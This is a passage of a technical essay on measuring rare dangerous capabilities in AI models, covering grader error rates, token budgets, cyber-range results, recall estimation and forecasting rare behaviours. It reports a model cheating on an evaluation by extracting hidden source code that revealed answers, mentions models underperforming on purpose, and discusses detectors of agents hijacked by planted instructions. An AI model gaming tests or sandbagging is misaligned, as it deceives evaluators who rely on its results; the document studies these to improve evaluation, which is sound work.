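Two successes in 100 attempts could easily be grading errors. If the grader passes 1% of wrong answers, a model that never succeeds will still get two or more passes 26% of the time. If the grader passes 0.1%, this happens only 0.5% of the time. So the first step after a rare success is to have an expert check it.

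A correct short answer may also be a lucky guess. Repeating the item helps rule that out, but it can take many attempts. A model with a true success rate of 2% has a 13% chance of failing 100 new attempts in a row, and it takes 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of another success. If all 149 fail, the rate is probably below 2%, but an expert-confirmed solution is still evidence that the model can sometimes do the task.

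The model may also have passed without doing the task. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task disallows, to get a better score. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how it detected and treated these cases. METR believes that prompt wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

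A success obtained this way does not count towards the skill that the item was meant to test, though it may be evidence of a different one. Someone has to read the transcript to find out. When successes are rare, reading the transcripts is practical and also more important, because one misread transcript could account for the whole result.

Rarity alone is a poor reason to dismiss a confirmed success. Irregular has proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 per attempt and a 2% success rate, the cost per success is $500. Few attackers would find that prohibitive if they could tell which attempt had worked.

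### Longer budgets

More attempts will not reveal a capability if each one stops too soon. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), about 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain required more tokens than the last. AISI also had to give the models a tool for keeping track of earlier work so that they could make good use of the extra tokens.

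An evaluator with a fixed token budget has to choose between long runs and many short ones. AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The tokens for one long run would cover 25 short ones. If the model has a 5% chance on every task in each short run, at least one of the 25 will succeed 72% of the time, which is much better than 30%. But if the model always solves one task in twenty in a short run and never solves the others, repeated short runs will still solve only 5% of tasks, and the long run is better.

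Some tasks are too long for short runs. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), no model finished a 32-step simulated network attack on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A hundred runs of 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed, despite using ten times as many tokens as a single 100-million-token run. Tasks that take a person longer also take an agent more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon on AISI's narrow tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

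Larger budgets don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. A model planning laboratory work usually can't run the experiment, so if it fails at a modest budget, a larger one is probably less likely to change the result than it would be in cybersecurity.

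AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several budgets to find where it is lowest. This does not work for a capability nobody has seen, because there are no successes to divide by. AISI is also developing a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. Before claiming that a capability is absent, evaluators should spend at least that much if an attacker could afford to, and publish the budget with the result.

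### Milestones and expert-guided selection

When a model never finishes a task, credit for partial progress can show how close it came. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) gave Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 models this kind of credit by dividing long tasks into milestones, intermediate results that the evaluator can check. An evaluator can start the model from each milestone in turn, as in the four-step example earlier, and multiply its chances of reaching the next one to estimate its chance of finishing the whole task.

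Suppose a task has three milestones and the model's chances of passing them in turn are 50%, 20% and 10%, so it finishes the whole task 1% of the time. In 60 full attempts, the evaluator has a 45% chance of seeing it finish at least once. If the evaluator instead splits the 60 attempts into 20 at each milestone, the chance of seeing at least one success at every milestone is 87%, and each attempt covers only part of the task.

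The multiplication again assumes that a prepared starting point doesn't affect the model's performance. The model might do worse because it has lost its notes, or better because the evaluator has fixed its mistakes.

Phuong and colleagues also used expert-guided selection, in which the model proposes several next steps and an expert chooses the most promising one. A simple way to estimate how often the model would succeed alone is to divide by the number of options at each choice. If the expert chose from ten options at three points, this gives a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if five of the ten options would have worked each time, the rate would be 1 in 8, so the estimate is far too low. Counting the guided success as the model's own overstates its ability, because the expert supplied some of the skill. Guided success may still be the right measure if the threat is an expert using the model.

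### What 32 steps reveal

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through on its own, are a recent example of measurement by steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In May, AISI added results for GPT-5.5 and for a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. Each model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

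| Model | Finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The difference between the two Mythos checkpoints is not statistically significant. If both had the same success rate, a gap of three or more finishes would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true success rates of 30% and 60%. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 84 runs at that price would cost about $7,000.

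The better evidence of improvement comes from AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The April checkpoint could not complete it, and the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned against reading much into the earlier failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range and never reached the industrial equipment. A test can miss a rare skill needed late in a task if the model fails at an earlier step that requires a common one.

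Step counts are most useful for models that never finish. Opus 4.6 never finished the range, but it completed 16 steps on average, so AISI could see that it got halfway. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models got steadily further as their computing budget increased, with no sign of levelling off.

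Average steps add less to the comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The April checkpoint averaged 22 steps, but its three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed. The other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. About four fifths of the six-step lead comes from those three finished runs, so average steps and the number of finished runs are not separate evidence.

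Models that complete the same number of steps on average can finish at very different rates. A model with a 95% chance of passing each step, whose run ends at the first failure, completes about 15 steps on average and finishes 19% of the time. Another model might never finish because it always completes 15 steps and fails the next. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, but the step count could not show whether it lacked a particular cyber skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Starting it from a prepared state just after the difficult step would help to distinguish these two explanations.

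### A harder range

By December 2026, AISI had a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost one further run to an infrastructure fault. A result of 12 of 12 is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

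Both Astra models succeeded in every run, but they differed in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had deliberately left a route through The Last Ones, so it knew that a capable model could finish. It didn't do this in Zero Energy, so if every model had failed, nobody could have said whether the models were too weak or the range was impossible. The Astra results show that the range can be completed, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative. That failure still doesn't prove inability. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

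A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The successes are still valid, but only as evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

### Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations

Fine-tuning can bring out a skill that prompts do not, and it is one proposed remedy for models that underperform on purpose. The evaluator trains the model on a few worked solutions and then tests it on other items. When items are scarce, this leaves too few for testing. If 4 of the 12 C items are used for training, 8 remain, and failing all 8 puts an upper bound of 31% on the success rate, compared with 22% for failing all 12. The evaluator can avoid this loss by splitting the items into three groups of four, training on two groups and testing on the third, and repeating until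 every group has been tested. This takes three training runs, and items that share a source have to stay in the same group.

If the model succeeds after training, it may have had the skill all along or it may have learned it from the demonstrations. To find out which, evaluators can give the same training to a control model that lacks the skill but has similar general ability. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data would be suitable controls for hazardous biology. Suppose the tested model solves five of the eight remaining items after training and the control solves none. If both models had the same chance of success, all five successes would come from the tested model only about 1.3% of the time, so the demonstrations alone probably did not teach the skill. If the control also solves four or five, the demonstrations probably did teach it.

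Another approach is to train the model on demonstrations that contain nothing about capability C, such as harmless tasks with the same tools and answer format. If the model then solves the C items, it can't have learned the skill from this training. This is also safer, since nobody has to write worked solutions to a hazardous task. But it may miss a skill that demonstrations closer to C would have revealed.

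How much the distinction matters depends on who can fine-tune the model. Anyone can train an open-weight model, so a skill it learns from four examples is available to any attacker who has those examples. If users can reach a model only through an interface that does not allow fine-tuning, a skill the evaluator taught it is weak evidence of what they could do with it, at least while the weights stay secure.

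Fine-tuning also requires someone who can demonstrate the skill. Barnett and Thiergart argue that it could work for known types of software flaw, where people can provide examples, but not for new types that only the model can find. A model's failure to find new types after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it can't find them.

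## Grading responses when almost all are negative

Elicitation can produce thousands of responses, and a grader has to find the few that show the capability. Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses and ten of them show it, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches 9.5 of the ten on average. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,990 negatives, or about 1,000 responses. Fewer than 1% of its roughly 1,009 flags are correct.

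### Why most flags are wrong

If π is the base rate, the precision of a grader is

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

Better sensitivity barely helps, because a grader that caught all ten positives would still have a precision of only 1%. For half the flags to be right, the grader would need a specificity of 99.9905%, or one false flag in about 10,500 negatives. To show with 95% confidence that a grader is this good, an evaluator would need to test it on about 31,500 known negatives and find no false flags.

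Language models used as graders can fall far short of this. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested them on rare illicit financial transactions. Counts from one of its comparisons imply that GPT-OSS-120B labelled 85% of the illicit transactions correctly but only 13% of the legitimate ones. It flagged legitimate transactions about as often as illicit ones, so its labels carried almost no information. A conventional machine-learning classifier labelled 57% of the illicit transactions and 95% of the legitimate ones correctly. It missed far more illicit transactions, but a flag from it raised the odds that a transaction was illicit about elevenfold.

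Specificity also depends on which negatives the evaluator uses to measure it. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors of AI agents that have followed an attacker's planted instructions. When 2% of sessions were attacks, one detector had a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. Some of the harmless sessions were hard negatives, meaning they resembled attacks. Changing only their share moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. In a capability test, the hard negatives are fluent wrong answers, so an evaluator who measures specificity only on refusals and obvious failures will overestimate it.

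The easiest remedy is to grade fewer irrelevant responses. In the running example, only 120 of the 12,000 responses are attempts at items that need capability C. Suppose five of those attempts succeed. Using the same grader to check all 12,000 responses for C gives about 120 false flags and 4% precision. Checking only the 120 attempts gives about one false flag and 80% precision, but misses any unexpected use of C elsewhere in the suite.

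Another remedy is to check the flags. An additional grader with the same error rates would reduce the 1,009 flags to about nine true and ten false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's. But two language models may well misgrade the same fluent answers, and then the second would add little. An expert who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 84 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for the full set.

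### Correcting a success rate for grader errors

Sometimes the evaluator wants only the success rate and doesn't need to know which responses succeeded. If θ is the true rate, the share of responses that the grader flags is, on average,

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

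*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the formula to language models used as judges. In the opening example, p is 1.0094%, and the formula correctly returns 1 in 10,000.

The formula returns the correct count of ten successes in 100,000 responses only because we know the specificity exactly. If the evaluator believes the specificity is 99.1% when it is 99%, the formula returns 116. If they believe it is 98.9%, the formula returns a negative number, which most people would report as zero. Even when the specificity is known, chance adds a further error, because the number of false flags varies by about 32 between sets of 100,000 responses.

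Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. With n graded responses, m0 known negatives and m1 known positives, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m0 + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m1] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Grading more responses shrinks the first term, and the third is negligible when θ is tiny. The middle term shrinks only if experts label more negatives, so it sets a floor on the rates the evaluator can measure. The table shows this floor for the grader in the example.

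| Known negatives used to measure specificity | Standard error of the corrected rate, from this source alone | Compared with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 points | 106 times as large |
| 1,000 | 0.33 points | 33 times as large |
| 10,000 | 0.11 points | 11 times as large |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 points | about the same size |

An evaluator with a million expert labels would have little need for the grader. Lee and colleagues also work out when a fixed number of expert labels is better used to correct a judge than to estimate the rate directly. By their formula, correcting a judge with 99% sensitivity and specificity is better only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between answers, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for correction to be the better option. Direct labelling also works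 poorly when successes are very rare. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain no positives about 90% of the time.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example of the floor. Its classifier judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar, and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 known negatives (3.2%). When the share of flagged pairs was below that rate, the analysis set the corrected rate to zero. With only three errors, the exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.7% to 9%, so the cut-off is very uncertain. A corrected rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that there were no positives.

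The correction fails when the grader flags nothing, because no value of the sensitivity can turn zero flags into a positive estimate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated check on conversations with a food-ordering agent. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the check's judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used the judge's quality scores. This evidence comes from one company's product, but the same fault could hide a rare success in any automated test.

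The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the responses used to measure them as on the responses under test. Lee and colleagues note that the two sets can have different shares of positives, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. This matters for rare skills, because evaluators have to add extra positives to the first set. But the errors may also depend on which model wrote the response. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a useless judge and one for a perfect judge, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's.

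Sharing one set of error rates between the models made the comparison badly wrong. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate under the judge's raw labels and 33 points less accurate after the correction, which gave a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++, which starts from expert labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine them, correctly identified the more accurate model but estimated its lead at 14.9 points. An evaluator who measured a grader's errors on last year's model should measure them again on the new one, whose wrong answers may be more convincing.

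Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a failure rate is below a threshold while accounting for uncertainty about both error rates. Their method limits how often an unsafe model passes, and they illustrate it with a threshold of 25%. The test would have almost no power at the rates considered here. With 100,000 graded responses, 1,000 known negatives and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a model that never succeeded would pass only about 5% of the time, hardly more often than a model right at the threshold.

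*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a few expert labels and many judge labels to estimate the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates together. Constraints on the error rates could help if the evaluator has good independent evidence for them. For a very rare skill, though, having an expert check every flag makes more sense. This removes false flags from the count, and with them the floor from specificity, so the evaluator only has to estimate how many positives the grader missed.

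### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Many graders give a score instead of a yes-or-no label, and the evaluator chooses the threshold above which a response is flagged. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, and the area under it is the AUPRC, or average precision. A grader that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC about equal to the base rate.

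AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be high even when nearly all the flags are wrong. Abbasi and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.879 but raised 12 false alarms for each correct one. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same error rates would produce about 2,500 false alarms for each correct one. Many researchers therefore prefer precision-recall curves when positives are rare.

McDermott and colleagues disputed this preference in 2024. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper and summarises recent work as showing that neither measure is always better and that the choice depends on how people will use the results. For example, suppose two graders each rank the 100,000 responses, which again include ten positives. Grader 1 puts five positives at the very top and scatters the other five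 evenly through the rest. Grader 2 spreads all ten evenly through the top 10,000.

| Measure | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Positives among the top 20 responses | 5 | 0 |
| Positives among the top 10,000 responses | 5 or 6 | 10 |

Grader 2 has the higher AUROC, but grader 1 has a much higher AUPRC. An evaluator with time to read 20 responses should use grader 1, and one with time to read 10,000 should use grader 2. AUPRC gives most weight to the top of the ranking, so if the model shows capability C in both an obvious and an unfamiliar way, a grader can get a good AUPRC by finding only the obvious cases.

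Doctors also look for rare positives. Jaspers and colleagues ran RARE25, a competition to detect early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. They resampled the test images to give 100 negatives for each positive and reported precision at 90% recall alongside the two areas under the curve. During development, one team had an AUROC of 0.78 but a precision of about 1%, no better than flagging images at random.

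Another team's development results show that AUPRC can mislead too. Its system's AUPRC was 0.31, about 30 times what random scores would give, but precision at 90% recall was only 1.5% because the system ranked some positives very high and others among the normal images. On the full data set, precision at 90% recall was 16.3% and AUPRC was 0.53, probably because a larger share of the images were positive. AUROC barely changed (0.82, compared with 0.83 in development). AUROC is therefore safer for comparing results across data sets with different base rates, while precision is better for predicting how much work the flags will create.

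For a rare capability, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is usually the most useful summary, because the evaluator can set the rate according to how many flagged responses the experts have time to review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, or about 1,000 false flags, grader 1 flags half the positives and grader 2 flags a tenth. At 10%, grader 2 flags them all. However, ten positives are too few to estimate recall precisely.

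AUROC is also noisy with so few positives. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) reports simulations in which random scores could produce an AUROC of about 0.75 by chance when one class was very rare. With ten positives and many negatives, the AUROC of a random grader has a standard error of about 0.09, so an AUROC of 0.65 is weak evidence that a grader works.

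### What it costs to measure recall

An expert can check every flag, but finding out what the grader missed requires labels on the responses it cleared. Suppose the evaluator chooses N responses at random and an expert labels them all. If the base rate is ε, about Nε of them are positives. Recall G is a proportion of those positives, so its variance is G(1 − G) / (Nε). Setting this equal to the square of the desired standard error, w, gives

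N = G(1 − G) / (w²ε)

To estimate a recall of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need 0.16 / (0.0025 × 0.0001), or 640,000 labels. Only 64 of them would be positives. At a base rate of 1 in 100, the evaluator would need 6,400 labels.

A small random sample of cleared responses is weak evidence that the grader misses few positives. In the opening example, the grader clears about 99,000 responses. If an expert reads 1,000 of these and finds no positives, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed positives is 0.3%, or about 296 responses. The grader caught nine or ten positives, so its recall could be as low as 3%.

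### Choosing which responses to label

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, reduce this cost with adaptive importance sampling. The evaluator deliberately labels some responses more often than others and then corrects for it. To measure recall, the method works as follows:

1. Sort the unlabelled responses into groups by the grader's score, and use the scores to make an initial guess at the share of positives in each group.
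2. Give each response a sampling probability q that is higher the more its label is likely to affect the recall estimate. Every response that could affect the estimate must have some chance of selection.
3. Draw a small batch using these probabilities and have an expert label it.
4. Give each draw the weight p/q, where p is its probability under ordinary random sampling. A response that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as usual gets a weight of 1/50.
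5. Use the new labels to update the estimated share of positives in each group and in groups with similar scores, then recalculate the sampling probabilities and draw again.

The estimate of recall is the total weight of the flagged positives divided by the total weight of all positives. With enough labels, it converges on the true recall even though the sample is far from random.

Marchant and Rubinstein tested the method on seven data sets, including fraud detection and matching records between databases. The most unbalanced had about 3,400 negatives for each positive. They mainly estimated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest or joint-lowest error on six of the seven sets. On a set of 53,753 product pairs with about 50 positives, random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten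 times that of the methods that favoured informative cases. Precision-recall curves estimated there from 5,000 random labels varied so much that they were useless, while those from the new method stayed close to the true curve.

These results depended partly on useful initial scores. When the scores were accurate, a simpler method that never updated its sampling probabilities did about as well. Both methods can fail when some positives have very low scores, although Marchant and Rubinstein's main experiments were not designed to isolate this problem.

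Suppose the grader flags 1,000 of 100,000 responses, including eight of the ten positives, so its true recall is 80%. The evaluator makes 2,000 draws, 95% of them from the flagged responses. The other 100 draws, from the 99,000 cleared responses, have only a 0.2% chance of including either missed positive, so the evaluator nearly always estimates recall at 100%. If the draws do include a missed positive, its weight is about 20, while each flagged positive has a weight of about 0.01, and the estimate falls to about 1%.

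Marchant and Rubinstein keep a minimum sampling probability so that their estimate eventually converges, and they suggest mixing in some ordinary random sampling when evaluators plan to reuse the labels. Neither helps much with a realistic budget. If half of the 2,000 draws were random, the chance of finding either missed positive would still be only about 2%. Scores from a different kind of grader might help, because they may rank the missed positives higher. Evaluators can also plant known positives among the responses, although this only tests for the kinds they thought to plant.

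### Training a grader from few positives

A better grader is the best way to reduce all these problems, but training one also requires positives. The RARE25 teams had 158 positive images and 2,937 negative ones. Many of them showed their models the positives more often than the negatives, or penalised missed positives more heavily. One team's AUROC averaged 0.95 on held-out parts of its training data, but fell to 0.77 on the separate development set, which included images from other hospitals. On that set, its precision at 90% recall was 1.1%. Another team noted that its results varied widely between test splits because each contained so few positives.

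All the teams trained on both classes. Jaspers and colleagues suggest learning what normal images look like and flagging anything unusual, which requires no positive examples. This could also reveal an unexpected form of a skill. A grader for language models built this way would probably also flag many unusual but harmless responses, so an expert would still have to read the flagged responses.

Training a grader on extra positives inflates the probabilities it assigns. Suppose half the training examples were positive and the grader gives a response a 90% chance of being positive, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 responses is actually positive, the evaluator has to multiply those odds by 1/9,999, which gives a probability of about 0.09%. This correction doesn't change how the responses rank, but it can keep an evaluator from setting the threshold far too low.

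Synthetic positives, usually written by a language model, provide more training data, but a grader may learn to recognise how they were written. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on synthetic records of agents at work and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark. None did better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. One of these detectors reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it on the second benchmark alone. They found that surface features such as templates and fixed phrases separated the classes within each benchmark. The benchmarks also differed in their tools and in how they labelled attacks, so synthetic text explains only part of the failure.

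### The nuclear-content classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could give the other a set of real examples.

NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed them to share it with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier and generated hundreds of synthetic prompts to test the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE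 team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that synthetic prompts were used for both training and testing. If the final test used prompts that were the same as, or very similar to, those from earlier rounds, its results are probably too favourable.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so there were probably only about 80 harmless prompts, far too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 3.7%. If 1 in 10,000 real conversations were harmful, a classifier with that rate would raise about 3,700 false flags for every nine or ten true ones.

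Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. It caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. It also wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news, when events there had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in practice, but its announcement gives no error rates for real traffic. The testers' prompts show that the classifier can detect deliberately worrying prompts, but not how many subtler ones it missed.

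The classifier flags conversations that look like attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon, whether or not the model could provide it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. That is a fair objection to treating the classifier as evidence about what Claude knows, but a less convincing one to monitoring, since an attempt may be worth investigating even if the model could not have helped.

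Evaluators could use the same division of labour to build a grader for a dangerous capability, with government experts supplying the criteria and checking the labels. Positive examples would be much harder to produce than the nuclear classifier's synthetic ones, because each would have to contain a correct answer rather than just resemble a worrying conversation. A model that lacks the capability can't reliably write correct answers, and experts who can write them may not be allowed to share them.

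## Estimating rates too small to observe

Even with a perfect grader, an evaluator needs about 30,000 failed trials in a row to claim a success rate below 1 in 10,000. That rate may still be too high for a model that answers billions of queries. Several methods estimate much smaller rates from a few hundred or a few thousand queries, but their accuracy depends on assumptions about how the model behaves beyond the evaluator's data.

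### A rate depends on the inputs

Safety engineers define a system's failure rate relative to the demands it will meet in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies this definition to language models. A model's failure rate depends on the probability distribution of its inputs, so two people who ask the same model different things face different rates.

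If a model fails all 299 trials on questions that a novice might ask about capability C, its success rate on such questions is below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to an expert's questions, which may contain details that help the model find the right procedure.

To carry the bound over, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the two distributions. If no question is more than R times as likely to come from the expert as from the test, then

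success rate with the expert ≤ R × success rate in the test

If an expert is at most R times as likely as the test to ask any given question, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is multiplied by R. With R = 10, a bound of 1% becomes 10%. If the expert can ask a question that the test could never have included, no finite R exists, and the evaluator has to assume that every such question gets a dangerous answer. If these questions make up 2% of what the expert asks, and the rest follow the same distribution as the test, the bound rises from 1% to about 3%.

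The choice of inputs can greatly change the measured rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write extremely long answers to randomly generated prompts. One model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary. When the prompts came from another model's vocabulary, the rate was 0.93%, about 59 times lower, and neither figure is the model's "true" rate.

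### Extrapolating from the most effective queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of queries to forecast what will happen with a much larger one. A query that fails once may still have a small chance of success, and those small chances contain information that a simple count of successes discards. The method has five steps:

1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour.
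2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. Among 1,000 queries, about 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about 1 in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln(share of queries scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line. To forecast the most effective of n queries, set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and turn the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

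The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern in language models, but they don't prove it holds.

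In an invented example, an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. The line passes through a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the best query and 1 in a million for the tenth-best, so a is −5.68 and b is −19.5.

| Share of queries at least this effective | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
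| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% (forecast) |

An evaluator who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would have less than a 0.2% chance of seeing a success, but the line implies that 100,000 such queries, each tried once, would have about a 12% chance of producing at least one. Someone who found the best of those 100,000 queries could repeat it and succeed about once in 60 attempts.

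The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the line had passed through 1 in 100,000 for the best test query instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the best of 100,000 queries would be 0.03%, about 50 times lower.

A few hundred sampled responses are too few to measure a probability of 1 in a million. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing a specific answer in advance and calculating the probability the model assigned to it. To use this method, an evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities and must already know the right answer.

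Jones and colleagues tested the method on 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a model trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of dangerous information. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

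The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

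Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which any response containing a key term counted as a success. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and predicted whether the best query would succeed more than half the time. The predictions were right in 75% of cases, which is encouraging, but the test took at least a million responses.

These experiments mostly measure how often a model complies despite being trained to refuse, and that rate may follow a smoother pattern than the rate of success at a difficult task. They also depend on the test queries and the real ones coming from the same distribution, which isn't the case when attackers learn from each failure.

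### Splitting a rare event into commoner ones

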